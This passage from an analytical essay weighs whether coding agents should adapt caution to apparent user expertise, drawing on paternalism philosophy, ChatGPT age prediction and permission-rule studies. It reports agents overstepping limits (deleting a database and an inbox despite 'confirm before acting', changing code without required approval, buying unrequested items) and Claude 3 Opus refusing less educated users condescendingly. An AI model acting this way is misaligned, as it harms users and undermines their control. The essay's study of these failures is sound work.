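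The 1 in 200 is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the real chance is 1 in 2,000, even a perfect measure isn't worth 2 minutes. If it is 1 in 50, b rises to 22 minutes and a perfect measure should go to everyone. We can't tell from public accident reports which is closer to the truth, because nobody reports sessions where nothing went wrong.

The chance of harm also has to be the chance that remains after the agent's other safeguards are applied. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. If it stopped the same share of real ones, it would cut a risk of 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,800. The expected loss would then be 40 seconds, so a second safeguard that takes 2 minutes wouldn't be worth using for anybody, even if it worked perfectly.

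The result is very different for measures that take less of the user's time. A single plain question before a deletion might take anyone ten seconds to answer and prevent half the losses. At the original risk of 1 in 200, it would save a novice 3 minutes on average, so the novice's net benefit is 17 times the time an expert loses by answering. With 80% accuracy, caution for everybody is better than adapting once that ratio passes about 9, so the agent should ask everyone. If automated review is already running, adapting is better again, by 16 minutes across the thousand users, or about one second each.

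### Experts with something to lose

The example assumes that extra caution only wastes experts' time. But experts presumably benefit from it too, since Grigorev is an engineer and his agent still deleted a course database.

An expert's net loss, c, is the 2 minutes minus the average time the measure saves them. If experts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 20 hours, a measure that always works saves them 1.2 minutes on average, and c falls from 2 minutes to 0.8. At 1 in 600, c is zero. So if experts are at least a third as likely as novices to lose their work, a measure that always works saves both groups at least as much time as it takes, and the agent has no reason to sort them.

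Experts may also have more to lose. An engineer who is a third as likely as a novice to make a given mistake, but whose system would take three times as long to rebuild, has the same expected loss.

### Losses that fall on other people

The 20 hours belonged to the user. Suppose the danger is instead that the florist's new site exposes the records of 2,300 former customers, and each loses an average of five minutes to scam calls and changing passwords. Together they would lose 11,500 minutes, or about 190 hours. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 200, the expected loss is 57.5 minutes.

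When more than the builder's time counts, even a measure that works only 13.6% of the time saves 7.8 minutes on average and takes 2. If an engineer building the same site is a third as likely to leave the records exposed, the measure saves 2.6 minutes, which is still more than it takes. It is therefore better to be cautious with everybody, even with a measure that was useless when only the builder's time counted.

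The florist spends the 2 minutes, but only the customers benefit, so a user who considers only their own time will switch the measure off. An agent that learns from what users tolerate will treat that choice as evidence against the measure.

### Users who game the classifier

Suppose half of the flagged users in each group convince the agent that they are experts to avoid the interruptions. Extra care now reaches 120 novices and 70 experts, so adapting has half its previous net benefit. Adapting is still better than giving nobody extra care when the benefit per novice exceeds 1.2 minutes. But it is now worse than giving everybody extra care when that benefit exceeds 7 minutes, down from 18.7. Gaming therefore reduces the value of adapting most when the benefit to novices is large.

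An appeal that only real experts could pass would have the opposite effect. If all 140 wrongly flagged experts passed and no novice did, the experts would lose only the time the appeal took. When the same 2-minute measure applies at every risky step, a 5-minute appeal saves more time than it takes by the third step.

### ChatGPT already does this with age

OpenAI has deployed a similar system that infers age instead of expertise. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and applies stricter defaults if it seems to. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the feature in January, lists the signals as how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use it over time, and the age they gave. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. The estimate can override the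 date of birth the user entered at sign-up.

Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users its system classifies as under 18 in a version called ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version restricts content such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and extreme dieting. Predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months can be moved to the teen one. OpenAI then emails them and prompts them to verify their age.

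Adults moved this way by an updated prediction can appeal at any time through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, the predictions stop for good. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, teens who get the adult version too early can use the same check to keep their protections.

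OpenAI defaults to the safer version when its system isn't confident about someone's age. Under the rule, that is a low threshold, which makes sense if missing a teen is much worse than restricting an adult. The appeal supports the low threshold by keeping c small, since an adult only has to verify once. But the appeal doesn't help adults who don't want to send anyone their face or passport. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes frustrated adults in this position but doesn't say how common they are.

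OpenAI gives no error rates in the launch post or on the help page. The only public figure seems to come from The Wall Street Journal, relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point, the system was classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million teens use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million teens classified as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

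That figure covers only one of the two mistakes. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so suppose 900 million of them are adults. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of those adults as teens, 45 million adults would join 88 million real teens in the teen version. At 10%, adults would outnumber teens there. Without the adult error rate, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has set its threshold sensibly.

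The most detailed outside test also had the worst results. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework, both during and after school hours. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, and the safeguards stayed off even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies.

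A week of testing on a few accounts is too little to estimate an error rate. The system also relies on long-term patterns of use, which testers may not have imitated well. Still, this is a bad result, because the conversation contained the best possible evidence. It also shows that the system is easy to game, at least for a while, since the testers only had to give a false age at sign-up.

An earlier audit found the same gap between noticing and acting, as none of the chatbots it tested blocked a user they had identified as a child. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) ran 1,050 scripted experiments on ChatGPT and four other chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026, mostly before OpenAI's rollout. It focused on children under 13, whose access the companies' own policies restrict. The chatbots' age estimates were 93–99% accurate when a prompt stated the user's age or school year. With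 only indirect clues, such as a favourite TV show, accuracy started at 19% and rose to 42% as the chat went on.

A coding agent would mostly have to infer expertise from indirect clues, and it would have a harder time letting users appeal a wrong guess. An adult can prove their age with a passport, but an engineer has no equivalent proof of expertise. The closest substitute is asking them to predict what the next command will do, and a novice could get that answer from another chatbot.

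Even a fair test of expertise would have to be repeated, because expertise changes with the task. An accountant who passed a test on ledgers would still need another one on access keys. By contrast, OpenAI can stop predicting a user's age after one check confirms the user is an adult, because that won't change.

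## Is it paternalistic or unfair to treat apparent novices differently?

If ChatGPT wrongly moves an adult to its teen version, they lose a few minutes proving their age. Many would object even if the proof took no time, because a company has guessed what they can handle and acted on the guess. The florist could object to a coding agent for the same reason, even if its guess was right. Part of the objection is about paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The rest is about fairness, because the agent does not interfere with the engineer, who typed the same twelve words.

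### The unsafe bridge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that adults of ordinary understanding should be free to do what they like "and stand the consequences", as long as it affects only themselves or others who agree to it.

In *On Liberty*, Mill allows interference with people who don't know they are in danger. If someone is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may seize them and turn them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and then let them decide, since nobody else can judge whether they have a good enough reason to cross. The exceptions are children and people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

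A coding agent nearly always has time to warn the user. The customer table won't change until the agent runs the command, so the agent can wait while the florist reads a one-sentence warning. That rules out most of the cases in which Mill would allow force. His exception for people too absorbed to reflect also fits experts at least as well as beginners, such as an engineer approving a fortieth command at midnight before a release.

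But the person has to understand the warning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin imagines that the person at the bridge speaks only Japanese and can't understand the warning. An agent that shows the florist `DROP TABLE customers_old` has similarly given a warning in a language the florist doesn't know.

Dworkin uses this example to distinguish two views that Joel Feinberg examined in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist would hold the walker back only long enough to find out whether they know about the bridge, then let them cross if they still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold them back anyway. Feinberg defended the soft view. Arneson (1998) writes in *Paternalism* that this view allows interference only when the person did not choose the action "in a substantially voluntary way".

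### Did the florist choose to lose the records?

The florist asked the agent to "clear out" a table, and the agent chose the command. If the florist believes that deleted records go to a recycle bin, they have agreed only to a deletion they could undo. They are like a walker who steps onto an unsafe bridge believing it is sound. On the soft paternalist view, the agent may hold the deletion until the florist knows that the records won't go to a recycle bin.

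It's different if the florist knows that they don't understand. A florist who says "I have no idea what this does, but the site has to be up by Friday" is choosing to take a risk, as people reasonably do with mechanics and surgeons. But the florist doesn't know how likely things are to go wrong, and probably assumes that the agent would warn them if the next step could delete the customer list. That trust is a reason for the agent to give the warning, but not to make the decision for them.

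Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and thought we should demand more of it when a harm is more likely, more serious or harder to undo. This approach suits coding agents. A vague "yes, go ahead" is enough for changing the colour of a button, but before permanently deleting something, the agent should look for some sign that the user knows what will be deleted.

The same reasoning applies to experienced users. Grigorev was experienced, but by Feinberg's standard he did not choose to delete the course database, just as the florist who wrongly believed there was a recycle bin would not have chosen to lose the customer list.

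Once the florist understands and still wants the table gone, soft paternalism offers no further reason to interfere. Only hard paternalism could justify continuing to refuse for the florist's own good. Mill's point about reasons also counts against refusing, because the florist may be deleting the records at the former customers' request, and the agent can't know that.

### Explaining, confirming and refusing

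Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interference with a person, against their will, justified by a claim that it will protect them or leave them better off. An explanation barely interferes, because the florist who reads that the records can't be recovered has the same options as before and knows more about them. Asking for confirmation interferes for a few seconds. Refusing to delete the table is the clearest case of interference, although the florist can still delete it in the web host's control panel.

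A broader definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also counts interference with someone's decision-making, including their access to information. By that definition, an agent that offered the florist only an archive and never mentioned that the table could be deleted would be acting paternalistically, even though it blocked nothing.

Economists have proposed a test for when such interference is worthwhile. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, call a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs other people little or nothing. An example is enrolling employees in a pension plan that they can leave whenever they like. They would adopt a policy when

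p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

The first two terms are the trade-off from the previous section's rule, where p is the share of people prone to the mistake. I is the cost of putting the policy in place, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits.

Asymmetrically paternalistic policies apply to everybody, so nobody has to work out who is prone to mistakes. A single plain question before a deletion does well on this test, unlike a dozen ordinary prompts. Refusal also does badly, because it stops an engineer who has a good reason to delete the table. Asymmetric paternalism supports low-effort precautions more than it supports sorting users by expertise.

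The better argument for sorting users by expertise comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Deciding by Default* (2013). A single default suits people badly when they differ a lot, but making everyone choose takes time and is hard for people who don't know the subject. A personalised default could avoid both problems. The florist would get a plain explanation and the engineer a terse one, and neither would have to find a settings page.

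Sunstein also sees drawbacks. Personalising a default requires information about people, which reduces their privacy, and in a coding agent that information could include how they type. People also learn less when someone else has chosen for them. A florist whose agent silently makes backups may never find out what a backup is. And a default based on past behaviour can lock people into that behaviour. An agent that rated a florist a novice in March might still treat them as one in December, after they have built three more sites.

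Defaults of this kind leave people free to choose something else. Wording an explanation to suit the florist preserves that freedom if the florist can ask for the short version, but a refusal that the florist can't override takes it away.

### The insult

Some philosophers think the main problem with paternalism is the attitude behind it. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), argues that paternalism involves substituting your judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is theirs to decide, because you think yours is better. You can do this without restricting them. One of Shiffrin's examples is refusing to help someone build shelves because you think they rely on other people too much, though they are still free to build the shelves themselves. By this account, an agent's refusal can insult the florist even though the florist can reach the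 control panel in two clicks.

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong similarly argues that a paternalist doubts someone's ability to make a good decision for themselves, but he adds that the doubt must be about how they would decide *if they had the relevant information*. The agent doesn't insult the florist's judgment by supposing that they don't know how databases handle deletion, because florists have no particular reason to know this. It would insult their judgment if it explained this to them and then assumed that they would still get it wrong.

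The usual reply to the insult objection is that good teachers also adapt to what each student knows, and few students mind. The UT Austin instructor, for example, gave students tighter settings than those on the instructor's own laptop. The reply works as a defence of explanations but is weaker as a defence of refusals, because the students had signed up to be taught and the instructor openly explained the rules and the reasons for them. The florist is more like someone who has hired a builder. A builder who points out that a wall is holding up the roof is doing the job properly, but one who refuses to discuss the wall because the client seems slow is likely to lose the client.

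Treating a user as a novice is more insulting when the guess is wrong, and it also matters what the guess was based on. An engineer who writes short sentences in a second language, and then gets a lesson on what "delete" means, may suspect that the agent judged them by their English, and may well be right.

### Should the agent say what it thinks of the user?

The obvious argument for disclosure is that users can't correct a judgment they don't know about. OpenAI seems to accept this for personalisation in general. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, has a new section on memory and context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. The model should answer fully and accurately when asked how it used context,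 so a florist who asks "why are you explaining this to me?" should get a true answer. It should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred.

However, an agent that volunteers the rating by saying "I have classified you as a novice" insults users and tells them which label to argue their way out of. The rating could also reach people who shouldn't see it. KIberblick describes an example from the Spec in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Coding agents write commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change), which a whole team may read. A message such as "Added a backup because the user seems inexperienced" could seriously harm a junior developer in their first month.

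The agent can avoid most of this by stating the assumption it is acting on. If it says, "I'm assuming there's no other copy of this table. Is that right?", the florist learns what they need to know, and the engineer can correct the assumption in a few words. If the agent keeps a rating of the user's expertise, it should show the rating to a user who asks, but probably not to the user's boss.

### When the customers carry the risk

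The florist bears the losses discussed so far. But many of the harms from badly built software fall on other people, and the paternalism objection does not apply to those harms, because Mill's principle does not protect conduct that harms others without their consent.

Paternalism can be hard to distinguish from ordinary harm prevention when a rule restricts one group to protect another. Dworkin's early paper *Paternalism* separates "pure" paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from "impure" paternalism, which restricts others as well. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it limits manufacturers for the sake of smokers. Dworkin still calls it paternalism because smokers could protect themselves by not smoking. The florist's customers have no similar way to protect themselves, since they gave their addresses to get flowers delivered and don't know how the website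 was built. Protecting them is ordinary harm prevention, like a rule against dumping waste in a river.

The florist's request contains both kinds of risk. Deleting the table mainly hurts the florist, so an agent that refuses for the florist's sake is being paternalistic. Putting the table on a page that any visitor can read hurts 2,300 other people, so an agent that insists on a login check isn't being paternalistic.

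Consent also works differently. If the florist understands the deletion, they can accept the loss, but neither they nor the database engineer can accept scam calls on the customers' behalf, however well they understand the danger. A builder's expertise may affect how likely a leak is, but it doesn't give them the right to expose other people to that risk.

This argument has limits. Nearly every website holds somebody's data, so an agent could use the argument to justify blocking almost anything. A book club's website that stores twelve email addresses doesn't need the same precautions as a hospital's. How much the agent insists on should depend on what could leak and to whom.

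### Models already treat people unequally

Fairness would be a minor worry if agents reliably gave apparent novices extra help and nothing else, but the record of language models suggests they may not.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3, all now long out of date. They put a short invented biography of the user before each question, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions covered science and common misconceptions. The models were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English, and least accurate for users with both. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. The researchers judged about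 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with about 1% for highly educated users.

Later tests used subtler cues than those biographies and still found differences. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typos, extra spaces, or uncertain and dramatic wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. These changes made the models 7–9% more likely to tell the patient to manage the problem at home. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal found that models gave people different answers on subjects including medicine, law and pay when their writing contained cues to their identity.

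All three studies tested models that answered questions, not agents that edited files, and newer models may well do better. The only relevant coding result in this literature so far points the other way. When Deng and colleagues replayed their vulnerabilities, expert-sounding requests got slightly worse security, if anything. Still, nobody had told the models in these tests to treat less educated people differently. A company that tells an agent to be careful with novices is asking it to treat them differently, and the agent will have to identify them partly from how they write.

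The overall accuracy of the agent's guesses can hide the fact that its mistakes fall mostly on one group. In the previous section's example, the agent wrongly flagged 140 of 700 experts. Suppose half of the experts speak English as a second language, and the agent wrongly flags 10% of the native speakers (35 people) and 30% of the second-language speakers (105 people). The total is still 140 and the average time lost per person is unchanged, but three quarters of the people wrongly flagged are second-language speakers. Few people will care if the precaution is a ten-second question, but if it is a refusal, the agent works noticeably worse for second-language speakers.

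Treating everyone identically is not always fair. Showing every user the same approval prompt in shell code protects only those who can read it. The fairness objection is strong when an agent refuses apparent novices or does worse work for them, but weak when the agent explains things in words they understand.

### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

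*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under the updated spec, the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots, a position close to Mill's.

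The detailed rules in OpenAI's Model Spec mostly favour asking over refusing. The fullest account of them is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Both ordering it straight away and flatly refusing break the rules, so the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception.

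If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between having the work done and doing it together. It mustn't answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture. It also needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, and losing the only copy of a customer list would surely be one.

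As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI can set rules by age that users can't switch off, and its principles for teenagers call for "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". The published accounts of the revision describe no equivalent for expertise, but they do describe a rule that would limit one. According to KIberblick, preferences that the model infers from context can never override an explicit instruction from the same person. A guess about expertise isn't quite a preference, but it would be odd to let it override a clear "yes, delete it".

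Anthropic's position is similar but puts less emphasis on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it their way. Where a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over their welfare. It should also care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it. On long autonomous tasks, a pause for confirmation is said to be most likely worth the delay just before a destructive action, and this advice doesn't vary with the user's expertise.

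Microsoft published its own draft rulebook in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The draft ranks human control above finishing the task, and a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). For the florist, this would mean more jobs that stop halfway and fewer unpleasant surprises. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

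These documents all describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models fall short. OpenAI admits this about its own models, and *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' published guidelines, found gaps of up to 20%. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The florist's case is difficult because it involves a deadline and a possible misunderstanding, with other people's addresses at stake. The closest example in the Spec is probably the one KIberblick describes of an agent that pays bills automatically. The agent asks before paying if the bank details on a bill have changed, and it would do so even if the user were an accountant.

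## Can users set the level of caution, or can the agent learn it from their choices?

The florist would have little reason to complain of being patronised if they had chosen the level of caution themselves. They could change a setting, for instance by telling the agent always to stop before it deletes anything, or the agent could adjust its behaviour based on what they approve and refuse. Either way, the agent doesn't have to guess how much the florist knows, but both methods work only if the florist's choices are a good guide to the protection they need.

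### Menus that rearrange themselves

Interface researchers debated these two options long before coding agents existed. They call software adaptable if the user changes it and adaptive if it changes by itself. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students pick the same 200 items from three kinds of menu. Each menu kept four items at the top for quick access. In the static version the researchers chose the four, in the adaptable version the students did, and in the adaptive version the software kept swapping in items the student had used often or recently.

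The task took an average of 332 seconds with the adaptive menus, 319 with the adaptable ones and 307 with the static ones. The static menus had an unfair advantage, because the researchers arranged them knowing which items the task would need. Even so, the 22 students who customised their adaptable menus properly were just as fast with them as with the static ones (301 and 302 seconds). The other five changed nothing or seemed not to understand how to. Four of them had used the adaptable menus first, before seeing a good arrangement.

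Fifteen students liked the adaptable menus best, eight the adaptive ones and four the static ones. Sixteen thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menus, although these were never significantly faster than the static ones. People like being in control, and being in control can make them overestimate how well they are doing.

A field study also supports giving users control. In *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002), 20 regular users of Microsoft Word spent four weeks with a stripped-down version that they could add functions to. Of the 19 with complete records, 14 spent at least half their time in it, and most participants preferred it to Word's self-adjusting menus. But Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) point out in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* that the customizable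 version was also much simpler, so people may have liked the lack of clutter rather than the control.

Gajos and colleagues add that users often fail to customise, and those who do often don't update their choices when their work changes. In their own experiment, the favourite design was an adaptive one that copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008), a later study, found that people were much more satisfied when the adaptation was more predictable and more accurate.

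When a menu adapts, a wrong guess wastes a second or two and the user notices straight away. If an agent drops a permission prompt, nobody notices until the prompt is needed. Predictability therefore matters more for an agent than for a menu. A florist who has learned that the agent stops before deletions will rely on it, and will be caught out if that behaviour changes without notice. The five students who didn't customise also suggest that providing controls may not be enough. The buttons were in the menu, but most of the five lacked an example, and the florist would probably need one too.

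### What people do with their own rules

The best test of user-written permission rules is Yan's experiment from August 2026. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

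One group approved or denied each action. A second group used automated review, where a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the user. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
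|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons. The second is also weaker evidence for automated review than it appears, because the reviewing model in this experiment could not block actions and passed all seven overreach actions to the user. The user therefore decided each case, whereas in Claude Code the reviewer can block an action itself.

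The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, the "allow" rules let through 15, and participants approved the other 133 at a prompt.

The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach. If participants had approved these at the same rates as the people who decided on every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, as much as that group did. So the entire shortfall comes from people approving more often. Some of the strictest participants had written "never" and saw fewer prompts, which raises the approval rate among the rest but can't explain why more overreach ran in total. Perhaps people approved more because writing a rule made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan's data can't settle this.

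Participants might have done better to write "never" more often. Both actions that touched private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked them without blocking anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", since they couldn't have known this. Overall, "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach and 11 actions that the tasks required. The four categories were very broad, so it was sensible to want to decide case by case.

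Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. Someone might be happy to get $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for. But participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, which is worrying. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they had written an "ask" rule for the category and were then prompted about an action they had ruled out. All three groups felt about equally in control.

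These were everyday tasks with nothing real at stake, so the percentages won't transfer to coding. Still, the prompts described every action in plain words, which most coding agents don't do. One prompt was "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", an action nobody had requested. About a third of the people who were asked about each action approved it, as did 17 of the 29 rule-writers who saw it. We should therefore expect less from the single plain question before a deletion. It is probably much better than showing `DROP TABLE customers_old`, but plenty of people will understand it and click "allow" anyway.

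The rules would be harder to write for a coding agent. "Never delete anything" would stop the agent from clearing up its own temporary files, while "allow deletions" would let it delete the customer table. A good rule would be something like "never delete from the live database without a tested copy". But the florist would have to know about live databases and tested copies to write that rule, and the rule was supposed to make up for the florist's lack of expertise. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose it, which Findlater and McGrenere's students seemed to need.

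Software also has to work out which actions a rule applies to. Yan built a model-based classifier for this. When tested separately, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### How Hedwig learns from approvals

If users won't specify their preferences in advance, the agent may be able to learn them as it works. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that does this in *Hedwig*. Before presenting it in May 2026, they surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Many respondents wanted the agent to check in at key milestones rather than constantly.

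Hedwig first compares each proposed action with the user's hard limits. The user types a rule in ordinary English, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", and confirms Hedwig's interpretation of it. The program around the model then enforces the limit, so the model's reasoning can't override it.

An action that passes gets a score from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It uses 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it touches security, how confident the model is, and how often the user has approved or denied similar actions. Each feature x has a weight w, and the formula turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

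score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

The designers set the starting weights using their own judgement, and Hedwig adjusts them after each decision by the user. An approval raises the scores of similar actions and a denial lowers them. The effect is bigger when the score didn't predict the user's decision.

The score then leads to one of three outcomes:

- **Above 0.90:** the action runs, and the user sees it only in the summary at the end of the session.
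- **Between 0.20 and 0.90:** the action runs, and Hedwig flags it for the user to inspect afterwards.
- **Below 0.20:** Hedwig stops and asks.

The middle band is wide enough to include actions that the user would probably refuse. The score is roughly an estimate of how likely the user is to approve, yet Hedwig runs an action scored at 0.30 and reports it afterward, unless a hard limit or another checkpoint catches it. Reporting afterward is tolerable for an edit that version control can reverse, but useless for a deleted table. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone.

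The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. In place of real users, they invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, wrote 20 past decisions for each, and trained Hedwig on them three times. A separate model, given each developer's intended preferences, labeled four of the 11 changes as needing a check-in with the cautious developer and none as needing one with the permissive developer.

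With the cautious history, Hedwig checked in six times and caught all four. With the permissive history, it checked in four times, all unnecessarily. Claude Code, which received the same preferences in the form of written instructions, caught two of the four for the cautious developer and never interrupted the permissive one.

This shows that the mechanism responds to a user's history, but it shows little else. The two developers differed by only two check-ins, in a single run for each. Hedwig also started with an advantage from its 60 rounds of training, and the count excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Shukla and colleagues fairly call the test illustrative. The judging model scored Hedwig on giving each developer what they wanted, so the test couldn't have shown whether anyone was safer.

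When Claude Code missed the two check-ins, it changed the signatures of two functions (the inputs they accept) without asking, even though its instructions told it to ask first. Yan recounts a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox. A preference written into an agent's instructions is a request that the model may not follow. If the florist wants to be sure that the agent stops before every deletion, the software around the model has to enforce it.

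### The user who approves everything

Hedwig's invented developers had clear preferences. The permissive one approved 19 of 20 actions and refused one extreme rewrite that touched many files. A florist who couldn't follow any of the prompts might well approve all 20, a higher rate than the developer's. Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins, so it would check in less often with both of them. Claude Code users as a group would also meet that threshold, since they approve more than nine in ten permission prompts.

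Some arithmetic shows how little a run of approvals reveals. Suppose that one action in 100 is dangerous. A perfectly careful user refuses exactly the dangerous ones, and a careless user approves everything. The chance that 20 prompts in a row are all harmless is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and in that case the two users leave identical records. If the agent began by thinking that each type was equally likely, then 20 straight approvals should raise its estimate that the user is careless from 50% to

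1 / (1 + 0.82) ≈ 55%

So an unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence that a user isn't checking, yet Hedwig would check in less in response. Salerno and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

The mistake also tends to persist, because it stops the agent from collecting the refusals that might have corrected it. Suppose a change to the florist's database starts with a score of 0.15, so Hedwig asks for approval. After the florist approves a few of these changes, the score climbs past 0.20 and Hedwig no longer asks in advance. The florist can now object only by reading the flagged items afterwards, which they are no more able to understand than the prompts. The same process works reasonably well for an engineer, who can spot a bad change in the flagged items and object to it.

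As a safeguard, Hedwig always checks plans that touch security-sensitive files, however permissive the user's history. Users can also inspect what it has learned and withdraw their trust for one topic, such as database changes, without resetting the rest. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and open-source systems for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, though most of the commercial agents they looked at do. But users who don't know they have approved something dangerous have no reason to revoke that approval.

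A designer could fix much of this by having the agent learn differently from approvals and refusals. A refusal could make the agent more careful about any action, while an approval could make it less careful only about actions that are easy to undo. The agent would then still ask the florist before its first permanent deletion, even after a hundred approved edits. Yan proposes a gentler version, in which the agent notices a pattern and suggests a narrow rule that the user must confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

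An agent can also misread refusals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. "No" might mean "don't run this command" or "don't do anything of this kind", and a single button doesn't let the user specify which.

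### A perfect copy of someone's mistakes

Better prediction wouldn't solve the problem. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with various services. They trained a system to predict each person's answers, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Even with no record of the person's earlier choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, because people's answers tend to be similar.

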